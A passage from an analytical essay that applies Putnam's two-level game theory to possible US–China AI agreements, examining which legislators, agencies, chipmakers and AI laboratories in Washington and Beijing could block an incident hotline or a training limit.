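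This evidence is much thinner for Beijing, which holds no contested public votes on agreements of this kind. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as official texts, spending, and the makeup of delegations. Several Chinese bodies sent people to the Geneva talks in 2024. An agency that does this probably has a stake in the result, but taking part doesn't prove that it could block a deal.

Even insiders often misjudge the other side's domestic politics. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals, and that most American officials never understood that Schmidt wanted the stimulus he was resisting. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied international crises, found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and mostly failed when they did. An estimate of a side's limit should therefore be a range, such as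 "between 50 and 65," and an American analyst should make the range for Beijing much wider than the range for Washington.

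## Who can block an AI agreement in Washington

Who in Washington must approve an agreement with a foreign government depends on the agreement's legal form, and the president has considerable freedom to choose that form. A president who expects to lose a Senate vote can often pick a form that doesn't need one.

### Four legal forms

A treaty under Article II of the Constitution is the hardest form of agreement to get approved. After the president signs it, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so 33 opponents could have blocked it. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but it does vote on any money or legislation needed to carry them out.

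A president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities. Presidents use this route for most big trade agreements, and Richard Nixon used it for the interim agreement on nuclear missiles that he signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. In the Senate, opponents can usually raise the requirement to 60 votes by refusing to end debate.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to conduct diplomacy. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can't override a statute. The United States used one in 1963 to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

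The last form is the political commitment, which is the most that the United States and China have made on AI so far.

| Form | Who must act in Washington | What it binds | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | The country, in international law; some treaties are also domestic law | By giving the notice the treaty requires |
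| Agreement approved by both houses | The president and a majority in each house | The country, plus anyone covered by the approving statute | By withdrawing as its terms allow, though the statute stands until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The country, in international law, within existing statutes | By withdrawing as its terms allow |
| Political commitment | The president or a senior official | Nobody, legally | By announcing the end of it, or quietly ceasing to comply |

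A treaty is much harder for a president to enter than a political commitment, but only somewhat harder for a determined successor to leave. Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to rule when members of Congress sued him. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, also without a Senate vote.

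An arms control law that dates from 1961 limits the president's choice of what form an agreement takes. The president may not commit the country to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. A cap on AI in weapons would plainly raise the question of whether this law applies. It is much less clear whether a commercial AI model could count as an armament.

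Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of important non-binding instruments every month, as it does for binding agreements. Congress learns about these commitments this way but doesn't get to vote on them.

### How to block a deal that needs no vote

Congress could make the SI Dialogue and the incident channel hard to run even without voting on either, most directly by refusing to fund them.

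In April 2011, Congress passed a spending law that barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China. The office's staff took part in talks with Chinese officials the following month anyway. The Justice Department argued that the ban was unconstitutional insofar as it restricted the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the White House office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. A similar ban on NASA has reappeared in spending laws since then and has prevented most bilateral cooperation with China in space.

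This history suggests that Congress would struggle to stop a president from warning Beijing about an AI incident. But it could refuse to fund the analysts who would have to work out whether an incident was serious enough for a warning.

Export-control law is another obstacle. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. Bessent wanted the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, and sharing some of what testers know could require a license. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies would have to run the dialogue, reports that officials used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The administration can grant exceptions for talks it favors as long as such restrictions are regulations,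 but if Congress writes them into a statute, the administration generally can't do so unless the statute allows it.

An agency can also block an agreement by being unable to carry it out. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models, but it can't license a model or stop its release. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward participant in talks with Beijing. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Treasury leads the talks with China but has a small staff and little experience with AI.

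CAISI's position is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its model evaluations. Asia Society concludes that when leaders endorse talks without capable agencies behind them, they get "a channel rather than a process." In Putnam's terms, the risk is a form of involuntary defection in which no one votes against the agreement. For example, the president could promise a timely warning that no office has both the knowledge and the authority to send.

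### Congress and the chip bills

The best recent evidence about Congress concerns chips, because members have had to take positions on legislative text. Three bills were close to passage in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) sets out their main terms, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China can currently buy under license, and Blackwell is the generation after it.

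| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
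| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allied countries to align their own rules |

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the AI Overwatch Act. According to his office's summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would forbid blanket export approvals. Before licensing even the less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access.

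The Chip Security Act leaves more to Commerce. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the department choose among several ways to check where chips are. One is a "periodic" audit. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that inspectors who come at predictable times are easy to fool.

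All three bills have supporters in both parties. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July they were set to become part of the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The last holdout, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, signaled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

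Earlier votes support the same conclusion. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access to chips, by 369 votes to 22. This is strong evidence because the bill dealt only with that subject. Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of a defense bill. Senators approved the whole bill by 77 votes to 20, so the vote is little evidence of what they thought of that provision.

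The president could veto the final bill. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, published in late November, described many Republicans as signaling support for tighter controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Congress previously overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill that became law in January 2021. Trump may not veto this one, because Banks presents his bill as writing Trump's policy into law.

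American companies and security officials are at odds over chip exports, but almost all the pressure within Congress is now for tighter controls. When Xi came to Washington in September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and his colleagues Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Export controls were at the center of the debate. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, says he warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access.

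The three chip bills would remove one kind of bargain. If they passed, Trump would have to change the law before he could offer Xi Blackwell chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. But none of this shows that Congress opposes an AI safety agreement, since a senator could vote for all three bills and still want a hotline.

### Commerce, Treasury and the November restrictions

The Commerce Department issues export licenses through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so it is a ratifier for any agreement that involves chips. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule to review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

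By November the administration was arguing in public about how Commerce had used its power. The dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that US authorities have investigated for diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 13 November Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, State, the Defense Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Mollman 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Commerce denied press reports that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House.

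The argument became public amid allegations, which Beijing denies, that a former Megaspeed executive with personal ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese spy. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia later reinstated him. For AI policy, the main effect was to make it politically damaging to defend loose controls.

Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS announced a new rule on remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the main changes:

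- Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is about 760 H100 chips' worth of computing power, going by Nvidia's published speeds.
- Data centers that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.
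- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, with an exception for qualifying customers with US headquarters.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. This also removed the export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

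The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

The rule's authorship was more unusual than its content. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

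The two episodes suggest that an agency's veto lasts until the president or his closest staff decide to override it. By Bessent's account, four departments and offices could not get Megaspeed onto the list while Commerce controlled the process. But once the White House became involved, Commerce issued a major rule that others had written. The president and his closest staff seem to override agencies only on subjects they care about, so a delay over staffing an incident channel might not get their attention for a long time.

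Even Bessent has been inconsistent about which Nvidia chips China may buy. On 13 November he said that Trump wanted China to have no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, he said in an interview carried by AsiaOne that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. The two statements conflict, because the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The January 2026 licensing rule supports the second statement. In practice, few H200s are reaching China. Bessent spoke of a shortage of Chinese orders, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips.

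In the same interview, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick. Congress may still pursue the matter. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Bessent leads the AI talks with Beijing and is also publicly identified with tighter chip controls. If Goldfien is right that hawks can win support for cooperation more easily, that reputation should help him defend a modest AI agreement in Congress, but it may make the talks themselves harder.

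### Chipmakers and AI laboratories

Companies can't vote on an agreement, but they can sometimes get others to block one. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with White House support, and Congress dropped the act from the final defense bill. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

Nvidia's ability to do this again has probably shrunk. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the same hearing he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. Members of both parties attacked him. Scott, a Republican, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized," and Warren, a Democrat, asked why the government let Huang put profits first (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen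 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia still has powerful friends, though. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump telephoned Huang twice while Huang was away from the company.

That week Nvidia also announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for US government audits. This matters for AI agreements because inspectors checking a limit on training would need to know where large groups of chips are. But the software and the Chip Security Act both deal with chips abroad, and Beijing would also want to know about chips in the United States.

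The AI laboratories' leverage comes from their control of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test advanced models. A June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. If Washington promised Beijing prompt warnings about dangerous behavior in new American models, it would often depend on a company to report the problem first. The laboratories are therefore ratifiers of such a promise until Congress requires them to cooperate.

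When Washington tightens export controls, chipmakers such as Nvidia lose sales, but American AI laboratories may gain because the controls slow their Chinese competitors. A limit on training would hurt both. The laboratories would have to give up models they want to build, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips to its best American customers.

### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, but the new Congress does not meet until January. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, would be in line to chair it under a Democratic majority. Talking Points Memo noted that Kevin Cramer, a Republican member of the committee, is already talking about "Chairman Elizabeth Warren."

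A new majority changes who can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. Trump would need Democratic leaders to cooperate if he wanted both houses to approve an AI agreement. The new majority matters much less for a treaty, because a two-thirds vote requires support from both parties anyway. Support for chip controls existed well before the November elections. The elections made the defense bill somewhat more urgent, because any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends has to start again.

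Two large national polls from 2025 show strong support for caution about AI, but neither measures support for an agreement with China. In April and May, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for a study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. It asked whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant slower development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

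The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This is closer to the idea of a limit on training, but the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

Neither number measures support for a deal with Beijing. Someone who wants slower AI development at home might refuse to slow down if they doubted that China would do the same. A better poll question would specify the limit and how inspectors would check it, and include "no agreement" as the alternative.

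Even a well-designed poll would not bind anyone. The Senate can ignore a majority of the public, as it did over Versailles, and Trump can't run for president again. Voters matter when senators expect to lose their seats over an issue. The Gallup and Future of Life Institute polls measured which answer people prefer, but not whether the issue would change their vote.

### A hotline and a limit on training

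The mild form of the incident channel, in which each government notifies the other of a serious AI incident without revealing secrets about the model, needs little from Congress. The president has already agreed to it. Existing staff could probably run it, and no company would have to give up a product. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) cites a risk analyst who saw room for an AI security hotline even though the Nvidia allegations were still an issue during Trump's trip to China.

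More demanding versions of an agreement would lose the support of more ratifiers. If the rules required detailed information about how a model had failed, the intelligence agencies and the laboratory that built it would probably object. If they required access to model weights, Congress would very likely intervene.

A limit on training is a promise not to train AI models above some size or level of ability. Trump could make one as a political commitment, but he would have trouble enforcing it, because no statute clearly authorizes a president to order a private company to stop training a model. The nearest precedent is a much weaker 2023 order by Joe Biden, which used a Korean War-era law on industrial production to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A lasting limit would need legislation, a treaty, or both.

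| Ratifier | Incident channel, mild version | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| President | Has agreed | Opposes strong regulation |
| Congress | No vote needed; could refuse money | Would have to pass a law, and 34 senators could block a treaty if all 100 voted |
| Agencies | Must staff the line and judge incidents | Must measure training in both countries |
| AI laboratories | Must report problems quickly | Must give up or delay new models |
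| Chipmakers | Little at stake | Lower sales at home |

The US win-set for the channel probably runs from a bare notice up to some exchange of unclassified technical information. The win-set for a training limit that applies equally to both countries is probably empty as of December 2026. Americans who believe their country is ahead would expect an equal limit to end its lead, so they would prefer no agreement. A limit that preserved the American lead and allowed inspections in China might persuade more of them, but Beijing would find it much harder to accept.

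This second estimate is less certain than the first, because Congress has never voted on such a limit and a single event could change what members expect to happen without an agreement. If people blamed a disaster on an advanced model, some senators who now fear losing the race might come to fear continuing it more.

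## Who can block an AI agreement in Beijing

A ratifier, in Putnam's sense, can be a navy or a ministry as well as a senate. Such bodies could therefore block an AI agreement in Beijing, even though Chinese leaders do not face contested elections and the national legislature does not defy the Communist Party.

One of Putnam's examples of undemocratic ratification is Japan's approval of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which limited the Japanese, British and American fleets. Japan's Navy General Staff wanted heavy cruiser tonnage equal to 70 percent of America's, but Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted a compromise of about 60 percent. Under the Meiji Constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and opponents of the treaty argued that the cabinet therefore could not set the fleet's size without the General Staff's consent. Hamaguchi secured ratification in October, after months of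 conflict. In November a nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died the following year.

The navy's leaders lost that decision, but they had forced their way into the process without holding any votes in parliament. To identify Level II in Beijing, an analyst has to study the written procedure and also look for people with this kind of power.

### The formal process

China's constitution gives the State Council the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of about 170 legislators who meet roughly every two months, decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements on its own, and ministries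 can sign some in their own names.

A treaty limiting the training of AI models would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. The SI Dialogue and the incident channel don't have to, because they are political commitments.

The Standing Committee occasionally votes down a bill. In April 1999 an amendment to the highway law fell one vote short, though it passed six months later. But the party controls who sits on the committee, and its chairman belongs to the party's top leadership. A treaty without the leadership's support is therefore more likely to be delayed than voted down. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and a UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. The United States hasn't ratified the test ban either, but the names of the 51 senators who voted against it in 1999 are public, while no comparable list exists for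 China.

### Who has authority and who has technical knowledge

The party leadership decides whether it wants an agreement long before a text reaches the legislature. Xi leads the party, the state and the armed forces. The Politburo Standing Committee, which is separate from the legislature's Standing Committee, ranks immediately below him, and its members divide the main areas of policy among themselves.

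Two members of the Politburo Standing Committee matter most for AI, judging by the profiles in Asia Society's analysis. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so official warnings about dangerous AI are likely to pass through his part of the party system. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science policy. He focuses on development but also talks about governance. In October 2026, he invited a group of foreign executives and business school deans to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing is promoting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

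The ministries and agencies below them have different parts of what an agreement would need:

| Body | Technical knowledge | Authority | Part in the US talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Little of its own; relies on outside experts | Represents China abroad, but can't direct other ministries | Led the Geneva talks in 2024 |
| Commerce ministry | Trade and technology controls | Export controls and other trade measures | Speaks for the trade talks that covered AI in September 2026 |
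| National Development and Reform Commission | Data centers and industrial planning | Planning and investment; can step into sensitive commerce cases | Sent officials to Geneva |
| Industry ministry | Technical standards, with help from affiliated institutes | Industrial policy | Sent officials to Geneva |
| Science ministry | Research and innovation policy | Research funding | A vice minister has attended multilateral AI safety meetings |
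| Cyberspace Administration | Security assessments of language models, with technical bodies | Clears generative AI services for public use | Sent officials to Geneva |
| Police and state security ministries | Cyberattacks and intelligence | Enforcement and investigations | None announced |
| Military | Tracks commercial advances that it could use | Military AI | None announced |
| Research institutes | Testing of advanced models | None over other bodies | No formal role |

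Asia Society finds the same gap between expertise and authority in Beijing as in Washington. Several of the Chinese institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network unveiled in February 2025. The association doesn't test models itself, although some members do. No Chinese government agency does the same job as CAISI, so CAISI's testers have no government counterpart to compare methods with. They could talk to individual institutes, but one of the best known, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List.

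The closest thing China has to an official list of AI dangers is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which its national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control over AI and its misuse for cyberattacks or for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks. This gives negotiators a shared vocabulary for the incident channel, but the framework doesn't specify which Chinese office would decide that an incident had crossed a threshold.

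Leadership of the Chinese side has changed since 2024. In Geneva, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the talks for China, rather than the ministry's arms control department. In September 2026, Xinhua identified Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade negotiations with Washington, as head of the delegation that met Bessent in New York. Four days after that meeting, the commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), so at least one Chinese ministry counted that weekend's meeting as a round of AI talks.

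The foreign ministry is still involved. On 28 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Beijing was ready to keep up exchanges through the AI dialogue and called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). He Lifeng has more political weight than the foreign ministry or the commerce ministry because he is a member of the Politburo, the wider leadership group around the Standing Committee. But Asia Society argues that the people who negotiate with foreigners don't control the institutions that matter most. Neither ministry, for example, can order the security services to share what they know about a dangerous model.

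### Which interests shrink or enlarge the Chinese win-set

Beijing wants self-reliance in chips, so it is wary of any deal that would leave it dependent on American permission. Domestic chipmakers such as Huawei have a stake in this policy, since every imported Nvidia chip is a sale they might have made. Chinese companies already supplied more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

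Model developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek want the best chips they can get now. Like the officials in Bonn who favored stimulus, they already want what the foreign government is offering. Chip imports are therefore a heterogeneous dispute inside China, as chip exports are in the United States.

Many Chinese analysts also suspect that American safety rules would preserve an American lead. They can cite Bessent, who said in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead," and that it would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world." Fudan University's analysis treats these remarks as a plan to compete over global norms. American officials, in turn, are suspicious of Chinese requests for technical access. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, but officials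 in Washington can easily take this argument for an attempt to obtain American technology.

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the leaders' meeting. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded with a related complaint, objecting to closed and exclusive groups and to drawing ideological lines in AI, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The summit went ahead, so this grievance evidently did not stop Beijing from talking.

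The size of the American lead affects what Beijing would lose without an agreement. Bloomberg Intelligence put the benchmark gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 15 percent early in 2026 and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An equal limit on training would freeze the American lead, so a smaller gap makes such a limit less unfair to China. But a smaller gap may also convince officials in Beijing that China will soon overtake the United States, which would give them less reason to accept any limit. Which effect is stronger depends on whether those officials expect the trend to continue.

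Fear of losing control of AI probably enlarges the win-set more than any other Chinese interest. The party already requires security assessments for large language models, and an AI system that escaped its operators' control would threaten the party's authority as well as public safety. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control fits this concern, as do the subjects Bessent has proposed for future talks, which include uncontrollable AI agents and terrorists' access to cyber and biological weapons. The two governments can cooperate against a criminal group without conceding anything about their own conduct.

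The same fear could make disclosure harder. Warning Washington quickly about a Chinese model would mean admitting that a Chinese company, and perhaps the regulator that cleared its product, had failed. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration might prefer to investigate quietly first. Nationalist opinion also makes it riskier to look weak toward the United States, although the party has considerable power over what people publish.

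### The H200 orders

Nvidia's H200 chip is a rare case in which outsiders can compare an American offer with Beijing's response. Trump presented permission to sell the chip to China as a significant opening. By the time he visited Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump told reporters that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips.

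Fudan University's analysis blames the American terms. Washington wanted a share of the sales revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Accepting these terms would also have meant accepting American authority over supply chain rules. In this view, the deal Washington called a concession would have made China more dependent.

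Beijing loosened its position in July. Officials told leading AI companies that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The United States had allowed the ten approved companies to buy up to 750,000 in total. Beijing's planned total was less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

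Even then, only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by mid-July, US Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licenses that Chinese authorities granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. For many of the chips, that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

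In November the Russian technology site CNews reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland (*Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге*, "Paradoxes of the global chip war," 2026). That number is uncertain, since Kessler had described almost no deliveries four months earlier. But two weeks after the CNews report, Bessent told CNBC, in an interview carried by AsiaOne, that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips.

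Bessent's phrase does not distinguish between what companies wanted and what the state let them have. The companies had asked for more than 400,000 chips, if Zafar's account is right. Beijing's rationing also suggests that the American terms don't explain everything. A government that objected only to revenue-sharing and tampering would have little reason to set quotas and ask each company to justify its purchase. Quotas make sense for a government that wants to help its model developers a little without taking many customers away from its chipmakers.

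Beijing may also have been bargaining, refusing a second-tier chip to get a better one, such as a Blackwell. Either way, American negotiators can't assume that permission to buy more H200s would persuade Beijing to accept an unwelcome clause on AI safety, because the people in China who most want the chips don't decide whether to import them.

### Does anyone but Xi have a veto?

During the Cold War, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a model of US–Soviet relations in which the American president cared about popularity at home while Soviet leaders faced no domestic constraints. Putnam criticized the model for leaving out divisions within each country. If Axelrod's assumption about Soviet leaders held for China today, Xi would be the only ratifier, and everyone else in the table above would only advise him or carry out his orders.

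Xi had the constitution changed in 2018 to remove presidential term limits, and he filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies in 2022. The party expelled He Weidong, one of the two most senior generals, in October 2025, and the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia, three months later. Officials who have watched this are unlikely to reject an AI agreement that Xi plainly wants.

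The AI talks have also advanced mainly through leaders' meetings. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in October that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China," China Daily reported. A foreign ministry spokesman said in July that diplomacy between heads of state has an "irreplaceable strategic guiding role" (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026)). The spokesman's statement is weak evidence, because a Chinese diplomat would say it whether or not the ministries had their own influence.

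Scholars have long described China's political system as divided. In the 1980s, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied decisions on energy projects and found that ministries and provinces bargained with one another, often for years, even when the top leaders had endorsed a project. Lieberthal later called this "fragmented authoritarianism." According to the Asia Society, Xi has kept AI policy "fragmented by design," with agencies that check one another and no single official in charge of it all.

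In April 1999, during China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, Premier Zhu Rongji brought a generous offer to the United States. President Bill Clinton declined to sign, and American officials published the offer. Zhu came under attack at home, and the minister responsible for telecommunications reportedly opposed the terms for his industry. The two countries signed a deal in November. The April offer would have let foreign companies own 51 percent of some telecommunications businesses after four years. The final deal capped their share at 50 percent but let them reach it after two years. The ministry could not stop an agreement that the top leaders wanted, but foreign companies lost the chance of majority control.

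That happened under leaders who shared power more than Xi does. The property tax is a better test of whether officials can hold back a policy Xi supports. In 2021 Xi publicly called for progress on the tax, and the legislature's Standing Committee authorized five-year trials in selected cities. The Wall Street Journal reported that resistance within the party had already reduced the plan from about 30 cities to about 10. In March 2022 the finance ministry said conditions were not right for expanding the trials that year.

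Even this case has another explanation. China's property market was in serious trouble by 2022, and Xi may have decided for himself that a new tax would make things worse. Officials could also have persuaded him without blocking him. Persuading the only ratifier is different from having a veto, but their effects on a proposed agreement may be hard to tell apart.

What agencies tell Xi, or leave out, can therefore matter a great deal. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States, and Biden later said that Xi hadn't known the balloon was there. Biden may have been offering Xi an excuse, but if he was right, part of the Chinese state caused a diplomatic crisis without Xi's approval. Afterward, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined. An official who answers an incident hotline needs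 permission to talk, and in a crisis the leadership may not yet have decided what to say.

The evidence suggests that signing an agreement and carrying it out have different ratifiers. Xi is probably the only person who could stop Beijing from making a political commitment. But if the commitment requires continuous work, such as detecting incidents and reporting them quickly, the Cyberspace Administration, the security services and the companies that run the models could each make it fail by delaying. Xi could overrule any of them, as Trump's White House overruled the Commerce Department on remote access to chips, but he would first have to learn about the delay and think it worth his time.

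### What outsiders cannot observe

Nobody outside the leadership knows how its members discuss AI. The Politburo publishes short accounts of some meetings but does not disclose who objected to what. A record with no dissent could mean that everyone agreed, that those who disagreed kept quiet, or that the argument took place before the meeting. Public unanimity is therefore almost no evidence about the size of China's win-set.

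In the H200 case, reporters could see the results by counting chips and interviewing companies, but public accounts don't establish whether Xi set the limit himself, approved a compromise between agencies, or left the matter to officials who guessed what he wanted. Washington's best approach would depend on which of these happened. If Xi set the limit, only a better offer to him would change it, whereas an appeal to him might be enough if an agency set it.

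The difficulty grows if China fails to keep a promise. Putnam warns that a government can pass off a deliberate breach as a failure to win approval at home. In Washington, a failed vote or a missing appropriation usually leaves records that foreigners can check. If a Chinese warning about an AI incident came a week late, American officials would struggle to tell whether Xi had withheld it or a regulator had been afraid to report bad news.

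Outsiders could learn something from how Beijing staffs the incident channel. If only the foreign ministry staffs it, the people answering the line will depend on other agencies to learn what has happened. A joint office with the Cyberspace Administration and the security services would be a better sign, because those agencies would have had to agree to take part.

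## Judging a claim that a leader's hands are tied

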